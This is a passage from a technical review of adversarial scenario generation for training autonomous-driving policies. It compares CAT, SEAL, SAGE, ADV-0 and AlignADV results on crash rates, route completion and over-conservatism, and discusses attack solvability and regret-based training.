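On ordinary recordings, the SEAL-trained and CAT-trained policies crashed equally often, but the SEAL-trained policy succeeded in 59% of scenes and the CAT-trained policy in 50%. In most of its additional failures, the CAT-trained policy drove off the road, which suggests poor control more than excessive caution. "Over-conservative" therefore describes it poorly, even though it meets the definition used so far, since another policy performed better at the same crash rate.

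There also can't have been many episodes in which the car never moved. Success, crash and off-road rates add up to between 97% and 104% in every test. (The totals aren't exactly 100% because each rate is a separate median.) So only a few percent of episodes can have ended with the car still on the road, without crashing, and short of its destination.

Hesitant driving can also result in a crash. In a merge scene from Stoler and colleagues, the CAT-trained policy slows down until a replayed vehicle, which can't brake, hits it from behind. In the same scene, the policy trained against GOOSE starts the merge too early and crashes, while the SEAL-trained policy waits for a sufficient gap and completes it. Stoler and colleagues chose this scene as an illustration and don't count how many crashes happened this way.

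They attribute the difference between the policies to the attackers. CAT's attackers were further from recorded behaviour than SEAL's and hit harder. Collisions under CAT's attacks had an average speed of 4.1 metres per second, against 3.0 for SEAL's, 4.7 for GOOSE's and 2.8 on ordinary recordings. Head-on collisions at more than 5 metres per second occurred in 5.9% of CAT's scenes and 3.6% of SEAL's. An attacker that drives straight at the car and never gives way leaves it few ways to escape except driving off the road, so CAT may have trained the policy to do that. This would explain the off-road figures, but the generators differ in more than realism. SEAL's attacker also reacts to the tested car and is rewarded for making it swerve or brake, even without a collision.

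### Six learning algorithms on the same traffic

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports a test of five training methods with six learning algorithms and five kinds of test traffic, using five training runs of each combination. This gives a much broader basis for judging a training method than a test with a single algorithm. The study uses 400 Waymo scenes for training and 100 others for testing.

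The five training methods are plain replay, rule-based attacks, CAT, and two versions of ADV-0. Both ADV-0 versions choose among 32 candidate paths for the attacking vehicle, favouring those expected to leave the tested policy with the least reward. One version keeps the path generator fixed, while the full version updates it during training to produce more of the paths that work against the current policy.

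On ordinary recordings, averaged over the six algorithms, route completion was 69.2% after plain replay, 68.2% after rule-based attacks, 72.0% after CAT, 71.9% after ADV-0 with a fixed generator, and 74.2% after full ADV-0. Three of the four adversarial methods raised completion, and rule-based attacks reduced it by one point. This small drop is surprising because in the original CAT experiment the same kind of attack reduced completion by more than 10 points and became the standard example of over-conservative training.

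The table below lists each algorithm's results separately because the six-algorithm average hides differences between them. Each number is the change on ordinary recordings, in percentage points, relative to plain replay with the same algorithm. The SAC-Lag row is calculated from that average and the other five rows, so its last digit is uncertain.

| Algorithm | Rule-based: completion | Rule-based: crashes | CAT: completion | CAT: crashes |
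|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.4 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| PPO | −8.9 | −1.9 | +2.0 | −1.8 |
| PPO-Lag | +1.0 | −1.3 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| SAC | +0.8 | −1.7 | +6.5 | −4.0 |
| SAC-Lag | +1.1 | −0.9 | +4.6 | −4.0 |
| TD3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | +2.8 | −5.0 |

The original experiment used TD3, so the TD3 row is the closest thing to a replication. CAT's benefit replicated well, with a drop of 5.0 points in the crash rate and a small gain in completion. The rule-based result did not replicate, as rule-based training with TD3 lowered completion by 1.4 points without reducing crashes.

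The loss did appear with PPO, where rule-based training lowered completion by 8.9 points and the crash rate by 1.9 points, a loss ratio of 4.7. The PPO policy's safety cost, which also counts leaving the road, rose from 0.60 to 0.66. The other five algorithms showed almost no effect, so a test using only PPO would suggest that rule-based attacks do far more harm to ordinary driving than they usually did. CAT's gains also varied by algorithm. SAC and SAC-Lag account for about two thirds of its average gain in completion, and its crash rate rose slightly with GRPO.

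The test also allows a rough estimate of how often cars leave the road. Its cost is 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, so the average cost minus the crash rate consists mostly of departures. On ordinary recordings, this remainder was 0.38 after training on plain replay and 0.35 after CAT training. Under CAT's attacks, it was 0.32 after replay training and 0.34 after CAT training, while the crash rate fell from 36.8% to 31.3%. Cars that survived the attack and left the road later could account for this entire rise. The test therefore did not reproduce Stoler and colleagues' finding that CAT training sends many more cars off the road.

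The ADV-0 paper also applied its method to two motion planners, PlanTF and SMART, that had been trained to imitate human drivers. On ordinary recordings, PlanTF's completion rate rose from 72.7% to 73.8% and its crash rate fell from 22.0% to 19.9%. SMART improved by similar amounts. The comparison doesn't isolate the adversary's effect, because the original planners had received no reinforcement learning. The right baseline would be a planner fine-tuned in the same way on plain replay.

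After fine-tuning, PlanTF's planned progress over two seconds rose by 16%, so its average planned speed did not fall. The progress figures correspond to roughly 7.8 metres per second before fine-tuning and 9.0 after, once the discount on later steps is taken into account. The penalty for deviating from 10 metres per second also rose, by 19%, which the paper attributes to a more conservative speed. The penalty could instead have increased because the speeds became more varied, or because the planner more often exceeded 10 metres per second.

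### The two constrained algorithms

Only PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag train under a cost limit, so they matter most here. The limits were 0.4 for PPO-Lag and 0.3 for SAC-Lag, an average of 0.35. The table gives the two algorithms' average results on ordinary recordings, calculated by removing the other four algorithms from the published six-algorithm averages.

| Training | Completion | Crashes | Reward | Cost |
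|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 67% | 21% | 40.4 | 0.62 |
| Rule-based attacks | 68% | 20% | 42.6 | 0.61 |
| CAT | 69% | 18% | 44.7 | 0.55 |
| ADV-0, fixed generator | 69% | 16% | 43.4 | 0.58 |
| ADV-0 | 73% | 13% | 49.7 | 0.47 |

Every adversarial method earned more reward and incurred less cost than plain replay, so there is no trade-off between the two to adjust for. Reward retention is above 100% for every method and reaches 123% for ADV-0.

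None of the five training methods met the average cost limit. Even ADV-0 used 133% of it, and plain replay used 178%. A policy that exceeds its budget may still drive badly, but unused budget can't be the reason. Because no method met the limit, the experiment also can't show which policy earns the most reward within it, which is the comparison a cost limit is meant to allow.

CAT improved SAC-Lag more than PPO-Lag. It raised SAC-Lag's reward from about 46 to 53 and lowered its cost from about 0.55 to 0.43, while PPO-Lag's reward rose only from 34.5 to 36.5 and its cost fell from 0.70 to 0.68. ADV-0 with a fixed generator gave PPO-Lag a lower reward (33.1) and a higher cost (0.74) than plain replay did, although the crash rate fell from 21.5% to 17.8%. This small drop is the only loss of ordinary reward from adversarial training in the published PPO-Lag rows. Since the cost rose while crashes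 fell, the policy probably left the road more often.

The cost limit itself caused a much larger loss of reward. When trained on plain replay, PPO earned a reward of 44.3 at a cost of 0.60, while PPO-Lag earned 34.5 at a cost of 0.70. Adding a safety constraint reduced reward by 22% and made the policy less safe, probably because the policy never got its cost down to the limit, so the weight on cost kept rising. Someone who compared an adversarially trained PPO-Lag policy with plain PPO would see a large drop in reward and might blame the adversary.

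### Slower driving in the SAGE test

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) also reports driving speed, which completion and crash rates don't measure. Its results give the best evidence that CAT can make a policy too cautious.

Their generator, SAGE, starts from a model that predicts how vehicles move. They fine-tune one copy of it to prefer dangerous paths and another to prefer realistic ones, and then blend the two sets of parameters:

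θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_real + λ θ_adv.

The traffic ranges from close to normal driving at λ = 0 to its most hostile at λ = 1. During fine-tuning, any path that breaks the rules of the map ranks below every path that obeys them, however dangerous the illegal path is. During policy training, λ and the share of adversarial episodes increase gradually, so the driving policy trains on mild attacks first.

The next table shows how four policies drove under SAGE's strongest attacks.

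| Training | Average speed | Completion | Crashes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 8.77 | 62% | 44% | 0.68 |
| Rule-based attacks | 5.99 | 50% | 33% | 0.72 |
| CAT | 6.85 | 58% | 37% | 0.70 |
| SAGE | 8.98 | 69% | 31% | 0.61 |

The CAT-trained policy drove 22% slower than the ordinary one, and the policy trained with rule-based attacks drove 32% slower. Both crashed less and completed less of the route, as an overly cautious car would. But both also had a slightly higher cost, so driving slowly reduced collisions without reducing safety violations overall. If this cost counts road departures, as it does in the ADV-0 test, the part not due to crashes rose from 0.24 to 0.33 with CAT and to 0.39 with rule-based attacks. This would resemble the SEAL test, where crashes fell but road departures rose.

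The SAGE-trained policy drove fastest and crashed least, so this traffic didn't require low speed. All four speeds come from attacked scenes, where slowing down can be sensible, so the comparison doesn't show how the policies behave in ordinary driving. Nie and colleagues report that the SAGE-trained policy also performed best overall on ordinary recordings. They argue that the gradual schedule kept it from losing its ability to drive in normal traffic.

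On CAT's own attacks, the CAT-trained policy had the lowest crash rate of the four policies, 29.8% against 45.4% for the policy trained on plain replay, and its route completion was only half a percentage point lower. On rule-based attacks, the policy trained against such attacks crashed least (29.3%) but completed only 56% of the route. Neither policy had the lowest crash rate on attacks it hadn't trained against.

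Nie and colleagues also measured the attackers, and their results only partly support the claim that SEAL's are more realistic than CAT's. Stoler and colleagues had found that the accelerations of SEAL's attackers were about half as far from recorded human behaviour as those of CAT's. In the SAGE measurements, against a car that replays its recorded path, the two distances were almost equal (1.54 and 1.56). SEAL's attackers had a lower penalty for implausible behaviour, 3.0 against 8.9, but crossed lane lines more often. SAGE's attackers had by far the lowest penalties for implausible behaviour and line crossing, but at full strength their accelerations and speeds were further from the recordings than those of SEAL's or CAT's attackers. The ranking of generators by realism therefore depends on the measure, and each team's preferred measure ranks its own generator first.

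### Own attacks, other attacks, ordinary traffic and real near misses

The table below shows the results for CAT and for each paper's new method. Each cell gives two percentages. The first is the success rate in the SEAL test or the route completion in the other two, and the second is the crash rate. Success and completion are different measures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. An asterisk marks a test in which the new method faced the attacks it had trained against.

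| Kind of test | Experiment and traffic | Plain replay | CAT | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT's own attacks | SEAL test | 32 / 46 | 32 / 32 | 42 / 32 |
| | SAGE test | 67 / 45 | 66 / 30 | 68 / 31 |
| | ADV-0 test | 64 / 37 | 67 / 31 | 70 / 27 |
| Other attacks | SEAL test, GOOSE's attacks | 41 / 37 | 35 / 27 | 44 / 27 |
| | SEAL test, SEAL's attacks | 33 / 50 | 31 / 34 | 38 / 36* |
| | SAGE test, SAGE's attacks | 62 / 44 | 58 / 37 | 69 / 31* |
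| | SAGE test, rule-based attacks | 64 / 46 | 63 / 39 | 66 / 33 |
| | ADV-0 test, ADV-0's attacks | 62 / 37 | 66 / 33 | 70 / 29* |
| | ADV-0 test, SAGE's attacks | 63 / 34 | 66 / 31 | 70 / 26 |
| | ADV-0 test, rule-based attacks | 64 / 31 | 68 / 26 | 71 / 22 |
| Ordinary recordings | SEAL test | 48 / 21 | 50 / 15 | 59 / 15 |
| | ADV-0 test | 69 / 21 | 72 / 18 | 74 / 16 |
| Mined real near misses | SEAL test | 28 / 38 | 24 / 38 | 38 / 29 |

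CAT lowered the crash rate in every row except the last. Under attacks other than its own, it reduced success or completion (the first number) in all four rows of the SEAL and SAGE tests and raised it in all three rows of the ADV-0 test. On ordinary recordings, it did not reduce either measure in either test.

The new methods outperform plain replay on both metrics in every row. The only row with recorded dangerous events comes from one experiment with 100 scenes, so the evidence is most limited for the situations that matter most to safety.

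### Near misses measured without progress

For a second test, on real near misses, the ADV-0 paper searches 500 further Waymo scenes for four types of rare event: a time to collision below 0.4 seconds, two road users crossing the same spot within a second of each other, hard braking or sudden changes in acceleration, and unusual patterns of movement. Each type makes up between 3.2% and 7.4% of the 500 scenes, or about 16 to 37 scenes.

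The tested policies had not trained on any of these scenes. The surrounding cars repeat their recorded paths in one version of the test and react to the tested car in the other. The table gives results from the reactive version, averaged over the four groups.

| Training | Near misses, share of scenes | Time in which only hard braking would avoid a crash | Average jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 90% | 70% | 2.8 |
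| Rule-based attacks | 74% | 49% | 2.1 |
| CAT | 83% | 45% | 1.9 |
| ADV-0 | 63% | 34% | 1.7 |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and a low value means smooth driving. CAT training improved all three figures, which seems to contradict the SEAL test. The four methods ranked in the same order by near misses with replayed traffic, so other cars' inability to brake doesn't explain the result.

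The two tests measure different things, however. The ADV-0 test measures how close the car came to danger and how smoothly it drove, but reports no crash rate, route completion or speed for these scenes. A parked car might well come first in this table, because it would have zero jerk, would seldom need to brake hard, and would probably have few near misses in reactive traffic. The near-miss count also excludes collisions, so a policy could lower it by crashing more.

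The ADV-0 policies probably weren't standing still in this test, since they completed more of the route than the others on ordinary recordings. But completion on ordinary roads is weak evidence about whether a policy stops only when another car gets close, as happens in this test's scenes. Adding route completion and the do-nothing policy to the table would show whether the policies were stopping, and needs no new training. For now, Stoler and colleagues' smaller test is better evidence about over-conservatism, because a policy can't improve its success rate without reaching the destination.

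### Why the papers disagree about CAT

The learning algorithm is the best-supported explanation. In the ADV-0 test, changing only the algorithm moved CAT's effect on completion from +0.4 to +6.5 points and that of rule-based attacks from −8.9 to +1.4. The SEAL test used a seventh algorithm, ReSkill, so a different result there is not surprising. ReSkill limits the policy to variations on skills learned from demonstrations by IDM, the simple rule-based driver. IDM has no skill for dodging an attacker, and a policy that improvises one may end up off the road, though nobody has tested this explanation.

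The rewards differed too. In the original experiment, the much heavier penalty for leaving the road strongly favoured staying on it, even at the risk of a crash. The ADV-0 test subtracted 10 points for a collision and 10 for leaving the road, and gave 1 point per metre of progress, 10 for arriving and a bonus for speed. A collision therefore cancels the points for ten metres of progress and forfeits whatever the car would have earned in the rest of the episode. With penalties this low, waiting rarely increases the total reward, so a test that uses them will seldom produce an overly cautious policy. Penalties closer to the real harm of a crash would make excessive caution more likely.

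All three experiments also start from weak driving policies. On ordinary recordings, the policy that Stoler and colleagues trained without an adversary failed in about half the scenes, while a car that replayed the human's path always succeeded. The ordinary policies in the ADV-0 test crashed in 21% of scenes. A policy this weak can learn a lot from any new situation, including an attack, so it can become both safer and faster. These experiments can't show what adversarial training would do to a policy that already handled 99% of ordinary scenes, which would have little room to improve and more performance to lose.

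We can't tell how much of the gain comes from choosing the worst attack, because none of the three papers trains a policy on randomly chosen candidate paths. ADV-0 comes closest by varying its sampling temperature, since a high temperature makes the choice nearly random.

Each of these three papers also tests its own method and ranks it first, and none trains a policy with either of the other two new methods. The ADV-0 paper leaves SAGE out of its training comparison because SAGE adds a difficulty schedule. There is therefore no direct evidence on which of the three methods produces the best driver.

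Tuning probably helped ADV-0 somewhat. The ADV-0 paper tries several settings of its preference learning and reports the return and crash rate for each. The chosen settings' return of 46.1 and crash rate of 0.240 match the paper's headline averages over the five test environments, so the settings were apparently compared on the test results. The paper reports no similar search for CAT. Tuning can't explain ADV-0's whole lead, because even the worst reward-margin setting earned a return of 44.9, against 42.3 for CAT. The paper also tests the checkpoint that did best in validation, but it doesn't describe validation scenes separate from the 400 training scenes and 100 test scenes. If the test scenes were also used for validation, every method's score is somewhat inflated.

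The SAGE and ADV-0 papers report opposite effects of CAT training under SAGE's attacks. It lowered completion from 62% to 58% in one paper and raised it from 63% to 66% in the other. Authorship doesn't explain the difference, because both papers have the same two corresponding authors, Wei Ma and Jian Sun. They also use the same simulator and source of recordings. The spread across training runs was 2 to 4 points in both, so the gap may be partly chance. The six-algorithm average in the ADV-0 paper may account for more of it.

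## Finding the cause by varying the adversary

When a policy fails the decision rule because it gives up too much reward, the tester still doesn't know which part of training to fix. The driving experiments with CAT show this difficulty because they differ from one another in several ways at once. Someone who controls the training can change one feature of the adversary at a time, retrain the policy, and repeat the whole evaluation in ordinary and hostile conditions.

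Four features of the adversary are worth varying: the strength of its attacks, the share of training episodes that contain an attack, whether any policy could get through the attacks safely, and the objective the adversary pursues.

### Order of work

1. Check the ordinary baseline. If it also stands still, the cause is the budget or the learning algorithm, and changing the adversary won't help.
2. Run a few reference drivers through a sample of the training attacks and count the attacks that none of them survives. This needs no retraining.
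3. Change one factor to at least two other settings. Keep the budget, algorithm, number of training steps and validation scenes the same, and train several runs of each version.
4. Repeat the full evaluation, including the no-progress share. Also record the cost during training and the weight that training puts on it.
5. Combine the changes that helped most and train once more.

Testing two alternative settings for each of the four factors would take 45 runs, with five for each alternative and five for the original setup. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, a million training steps on a machine with two GPUs took 4.0 hours with CAT and 5.9 hours with the full version of ADV-0. At a million steps per run, all 45 runs would take about 7.5 to 11 days on that machine.

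| Factor | Change to make | Expected pattern if this factor is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Weaken every attack in steps | Ordinary reward rises gradually, and cost under the test attacks rises toward the budget |
| Share | Use the same attacks in fewer episodes | Ordinary reward rises, while driving under attack changes little at first |
| Solvability | Remove attacks that no reference driver survives | Training cost falls below the budget, the weight on cost stops rising, and the policy moves again in all traffic |
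| Objective | Choose attacks by a different criterion | The mix of failures changes, for example from road departures to collisions |

These patterns follow from how the training works, and published experiments test only parts of them. The strength of the attacks and the share of episodes that contain them are the hardest to tell apart. At the junction, a policy that can't recognise hostile traffic responds only to the average collision risk, so training with a 20% risk in half of the episodes produces the same policy as training with a 10.5% risk in all of them.

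The tester can narrow down the cause by training the policy again with an extra input that marks the attacked episodes. If the policy's reward in ordinary traffic recovers, it had been treating all traffic as hostile because it couldn't distinguish attacked episodes from ordinary ones. If the policy still doesn't move in ordinary traffic, unsolvable attacks are a more likely cause.

### Strength

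An adversary's strength can be measured by how far it may shift the probabilities of what happens next. With total variation distance, a radius of σ lets it move up to σ of the probability from good outcomes to bad ones. At the junction, it could raise the collision risk from 0.01 to 0.01 + σ. A policy with a budget of 0.05 could then cross at most 0.05 / (0.01 + σ) of the time. The last column of the table gives the policy's cost against a fixed test attack with a collision risk of 0.20.

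| Radius σ | Collision risk in training | Share of episodes in which it crosses | Ordinary reward | Cost under the test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100% | 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | 100% | 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.09 | 0.10 | 50% | 5 | 0.10 |
| 0.19 | 0.20 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.39 | 0.40 | 12.5% | 1.25 | 0.025 |

Up to a radius of 0.04, the adversary has no effect. Beyond that, each doubling of the training risk halves the reward. Under the test attack, the policy trained at a radius of 0.19 uses its entire budget, while the one trained at 0.39 uses only half. Training against a weaker adversary than the one at 0.39 would therefore have produced a policy that earned twice the reward and still stayed within budget.

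*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) studies this kind of adversary with several agents learning at once. Robust training lowered the nominal return from 0.366 to about 0.33–0.35, a loss of 4% to 10%. Under a large shift in the probabilities, it raised the return from 0.037 to as much as 0.254. The loss is small relative to the gain, but the agents had no cost constraint, so the result shows robustness of reward and not what would happen under a safety budget.

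Ghosh and colleagues allow their adversary to change only the frequency of events that already occur in ordinary conditions. They need this restriction because their agents learn only from ordinary interaction and would never see anything else. In traffic, such an adversary could make hard braking more common but couldn't introduce a manoeuvre that no driver performs.

ADV-0 has a different control for strength. It leaves the candidate attacks as they are and changes how strongly the adversary prefers the worst one. If Ĵₖ is the return that the driving policy would probably earn against path k, the adversary picks that path with a probability proportional to

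exp(−Ĵₖ / τ),

where τ is the temperature. Near zero, the adversary always picks the worst path, and at a very high temperature it picks at random.

The paper compared a temperature near zero with settings of 0.1 and 5.0, and 0.1 worked best. At 5.0, the attacks exposed the policy's weaknesses too rarely. A temperature near zero produces near-worst-case attacks, and the paper attributes its poorer results to the attacker overwhelming the policy early in training. If that explanation is right, starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training should avoid the early damage.

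A temperature is hard to interpret without knowing how much the returns vary. ADV-0 estimates returns in points, with one point per metre of progress. If the formula uses these estimates unscaled, then at a temperature of 0.1 the adversary is about 22,000 times as likely to pick a path on which the policy's return is one point lower. The "moderate" setting would then differ from the worst case only when several paths are almost equally bad. At 5.0, a path with a return 10 points lower would still be about seven times as likely, so even the high setting would not be close to random.

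Reporting how the chosen attacks affect the policy's return is more informative. In a separate test of ADV-0, policies earned an average return of 43.2 against paths drawn at random from the generator and 29.9 against the path with the lowest estimated return. Reporting both averages for each temperature would let readers compare attack strength across papers.

### Share of adversarial episodes

In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) varied the number of adversarial examples used to train a planner that proposes a car's path. They combined preference training with imitation rather than using reinforcement learning. Each example pairs a good path with a bad one, and training makes the planner more likely to propose the good one. To create the adversarial examples, they inserted a car that cuts in, moves out of the lane or brakes hard. They kept the cases in which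 the planner's path led to a crash or came within two seconds of one, and paired that path with a better one they had calculated.

| Adversarial pairs | Share of training pairs | Collisions, car cuts in | Collisions, car moves out | Collisions, car brakes | Peak braking of the tested car, m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 18.5% | 1.0% | 53.5% | 1.2 |
| 162 | about 10% | 19.6% | 0.1% | 54.8% | 2.2 |
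| 500 | 25% | 17.1% | 0.0% | 51.1% | 4.0 |

Collisions rose slightly in two of the three groups at 10% and fell in all three at 25%, by at most 2.4 points. Braking changed far more than safety did, and its peak more than tripled. The test scenes were new, but the attacks came from the same 54 scripts as the training examples, so these small gains may not carry over to other attacks.

Harder braking under attack could mean that the planner is too cautious in general, and measuring progress on ordinary scenes would test this. Li and colleagues instead measured comfort on those scenes and found no violations with any of the three planners. But in one of their road tests, a vehicle with a differently trained planner also had no violations, even though it crept 72 metres at no more than 0.23 metres per second and then stopped. They added a progress check to detect such runs.

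The experiment also changed more than the share. The larger set had three times as many different attacks, and both adversarial versions got extra training that the original planner did not. To vary only the share, a tester should keep the set of attacks and the number of training steps fixed and change how often training draws an attack.

A driving experiment with reinforcement learning used a much higher share of attacked episodes. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) propose AlignADV, which raises the probability of generating a new attack from zero at the start of training to 90% at the halfway point. The remaining episodes come from a library that holds each recorded scene and up to five attacked versions of it. Once the library is full, a uniform draw gives an unmodified recording one time in six, so at the 90% rate fewer than 2% of episodes would contain ordinary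 traffic.

Even so, the resulting policy completed 79.3% of the route in ordinary traffic, compared with 73.7% for a policy trained on recordings alone. So a high share of attacks doesn't always make a policy too cautious. But this policy still had much room to improve at ordinary driving, and nearly all the attacks it faced were solvable.

### Solvability

Unsolvable attacks should leave the clearest trace, because they add cost that the policy can do nothing about. Suppose that in a share u of training episodes at the junction, another vehicle hits the car even if it waits. The other episodes are hostile in the usual way, with a collision risk of 0.20 for crossing. If the car crosses in a share q of those, the expected cost is

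u + (1 − u) × 0.20q.

With u at 3%, the unavoidable collisions use up more than half of the 0.05 budget, so the car can cross about 10% of the time instead of 25%. With u at 6%, no policy can meet the budget, and the car never crosses, even in ordinary traffic.

You can check for this quickly by temporarily raising the budget. With u at 6%, a budget of 0.08 would let the car cross about 11% of the time instead of never. If the attacks were merely strong, the same change would raise the crossing rate from 25% to 40%. A policy that starts moving only when the budget passes some threshold probably faces a cost it can't avoid.

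Mei and colleagues judge whether an attack is solvable by using a single rule-based driver that knows in advance where every other vehicle will go. An attack counts as solvable if this driver avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route.

This check can be wrong in both directions. The driver can brake or speed up but follows its lane without swerving, so it fails attacks that a car could escape only by swerving. It may also survive attacks that a driver without knowledge of the future couldn't anticipate. FREA and ScenePilot estimate feasibility in other ways and make different errors, so they would be useful cross-checks.

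To make the attacks solvable, they fine-tuned the attack generator on pairs of paths, one the driver had survived and one it had not. The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20 (about 4% to 0.1%). The attacks stayed about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after.

Unsolvable paths could ruin a policy even if they make up only four per cent of all candidates, because the adversary picks the candidate most likely to hit the car, and such paths are more likely than average to be unsolvable. Testers should directly count the unsolvable share among the chosen attacks, because that share affects training.

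The driving policies trained with TD3, and the test used 98 other recorded scenes. Unconstrained attacks here means CAT.

| Training | Crashes, ordinary | Completion, ordinary | Crashes, under attack | Completion, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 73.69% ± 1.99 | 40.31% | 65.77% |
| Unconstrained attacks | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 75.73% ± 1.53 | 35.77% | 67.68% |
| Solvable attacks | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 77.84% ± 1.14 | 33.27% | 70.10% |
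| Full method | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 79.30% ± 1.54 | 31.37% | 71.66% |

Making the attacks solvable lowered the ordinary crash rate by 1.16 points, which is less than the spread of either figure and could easily be chance. Route completion rose by 2.11 points, more than either spread, so the evidence for better route completion is stronger than the evidence for fewer crashes.

It is not evidence of a cure for over-conservatism, though, because the policy was not over-conservative to begin with. Mei and colleagues argue that unsolvable attacks make policies drive too conservatively, but in their own results, the policy trained on unconstrained attacks completed two points more of the ordinary route than the policy trained on recordings. Testing their argument would require starting with a policy whose ordinary route completion had fallen, removing the unsolvable attacks from training, and checking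 whether completion recovered.

Solvability explains only part of the full method's gain, because the method also changes which scenes the policy trains on. A second network predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene, and training draws scenes in proportion to the predicted chance of failure. Ordinary crashes fell by 4.15 points between unconstrained attacks and the full method, and 2.99 of those points came with the change in sampling. The two changes also depend on each other, because a sampler that favours likely failures would keep returning to unsolvable scenes if the generator produced many of them.

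Another version of the sampler ranked scenes by a fixed difficulty score. Its policy crashed about as often in ordinary traffic as the one with random sampling (14.70% against 14.79%), but it completed 3.4 points less of the route and had a higher average safety cost (0.468 against 0.432). If that cost includes leaving the road, as it does in the ADV-0 experiments, this policy probably drove off the road more often, and the cause of its lower route completion would be poor control rather than excess caution.

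### The adversary's objective

An adversary that targets only collisions gives the policy little practice at avoiding other failures. The ADV-0 paper compared two ways of choosing an attack against policies at several stages of training. Choosing the path most likely to cause a collision led to crashes in 57% of episodes and other failures in 8%. Choosing the path with the lowest estimated return led to crashes in 51% and other failures, which can include leaving the road, in 21%. This may partly explain why the CAT-trained policy in the SEAL test crashed less but left the road more often.

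An adversary that minimises return has its own weakness, because impossible levels lower a policy's return most reliably. (A level is one setting of the environment, such as a scene with a particular attack.) Suppose there are two levels. In the first, the car earns 10 for crossing and 0 for waiting. In the second, another vehicle hits the car whatever the car does, and the return is −10.

| | Passable level | Impossible level |
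|---|---|---|
| Return from crossing | 10 | −10 |
| Return from waiting | 0 | −10 |
| Regret of crossing | 0 | 0 |
| Regret of waiting | 10 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises return always picks the impossible level. Crossing and waiting are equally bad there, so training doesn't favour crossing, and the policy may end up waiting everywhere.

Regret is the difference between the best return that any policy could earn on a level and the return that this policy earns:

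regret(π, level) = max over policies π′ of R(π′, level) − R(π, level).

An impossible level has zero regret, because no other policy would do better. An adversary that maximises regret therefore picks the passable level for as long as the car waits there, and the policy learns to cross. A policy that makes its largest regret as small as possible is called a minimax regret policy. (In learning theory, including the work of Ghosh and colleagues, regret usually means the total reward lost while learning, which is a different quantity.)

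Nobody knows the best possible return on a complicated level, so it has to be estimated. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced PAIRED, which trains a second policy to provide the estimate. The adversary earns reward for levels on which the second policy does much better than the first, and earns nothing if both fail. Because the estimate depends on the second policy's skill, it can't distinguish a level that is possible but too hard for both policies from an impossible one.

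The rule-based driver in AlignADV could serve as the second policy. At present it only helps steer the generator away from unsolvable paths, and the adversary still picks the most dangerous remaining path. Ranking the candidate paths by how much the rule-based driver outperforms the learning policy would rank them by estimated regret instead.

### Why regret training can stall

Some regret is unavoidable because the policy lacks information. Suppose a car reaches a blind corner, and the road beyond is clear in one level and blocked in another. Crossing earns 10 if the road is clear and −10 if it is blocked, and waiting earns 0. If the car crosses with probability q, its regret is 10 − 10q on the clear level and 10q on the blocked one. The larger of these regrets is smallest at q = 0.5, where both are 5.

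The car might also face a roundabout with good visibility, where it earns 6 out of a possible 10, so its regret is 4. An adversary that maximises regret never sends the car there, even though it could still gain 4 points. It keeps sending the car to the blind corner, where the car has nothing left to learn. The policy already has the lowest possible maximum regret, so training is finished by that criterion.

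Beukman, Coward and colleagues describe this problem in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). Their method, ReMiDi, keeps the policy's behaviour fixed in situations where it can't lower the worst regret further, then looks for the highest regret among the situations the policy can tell apart from those. In the example, it would keep the policy's behaviour at the blind corner fixed and train on the roundabout.

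A tester can recognise a stall by plotting regret separately for each kind of scenario. In a stall, one kind stays at a constant, high regret and takes up most of the training, while the policy remains mediocre on the kinds it rarely trains on. This could look like over-conservatism in ordinary traffic, and weakening the attacks might not help.

### Regret and the cost budget

PAIRED and ReMiDi define regret on reward alone, so minimizing it doesn't enforce a cost budget. In hostile traffic at the junction, the policy that crosses a quarter of the time earns a reward of 2.5, and a policy that always crosses earns 10. The cautious policy's regret is therefore 7.5, and training would push it to cross every time, which would raise its cost to 0.20, four times the budget.

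A version for constrained policies would compare the policy only with others that meet the budget d on that level:

regret(π, level) = max over policies π′ with C(π′, level) ≤ d of R(π′, level) − R(π, level).

In hostile traffic, the best policy within the budget earns 2.5, so the cautious policy has no regret. In ordinary traffic, the best policy earns 10, so the cautious policy's regret is 7.5. The adversary would then choose ordinary traffic, where the policy is too cautious. If the policy can tell which kind of traffic it is in, it can learn to cross in ordinary traffic without crossing more often under attack.

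The policy itself still needs a cost constraint, because a policy that exceeds the budget can have negative regret. Regret is undefined on levels where no policy meets the budget, so the tester should leave those levels out.

### When two factors work together

Changing one factor at a time can miss causes that act only in combination. Results from the ADV-0 paper show this when arranged in a table. Each cell gives the average return and crash rate over five kinds of test traffic, four of them hostile.

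| Adversary's objective | Fixed generator | Generator that adapts during training |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 42.3, 27.9% (CAT) | 42.8, 27.0% |
| Lowest return | 42.7, 25.8% | 46.1, 24.0% |

Changing either factor alone adds about half a point to CAT's return, but changing both adds 3.8 points. Someone who tried only the single changes might have concluded that neither was worth pursuing.

The cells don't match perfectly because CAT has its own rule for choosing among the candidate paths, and the collision-seeking version with an adaptive generator may have used the collision objective only to update the generator. The averages also mix ordinary and hostile traffic, so they can't show whether any of these adversaries made the policy over-conservative.

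The generator also has to keep adapting. One comparison with TD3 used a generator that was tuned once against the untrained policy and then left fixed. The resulting policy completed more of the route than one trained on recordings alone (71.8% against 67.2%) but crashed more often (37.8% against 34.4%). These outdated attacks seem to have made the policy bolder, the opposite of over-conservatism.

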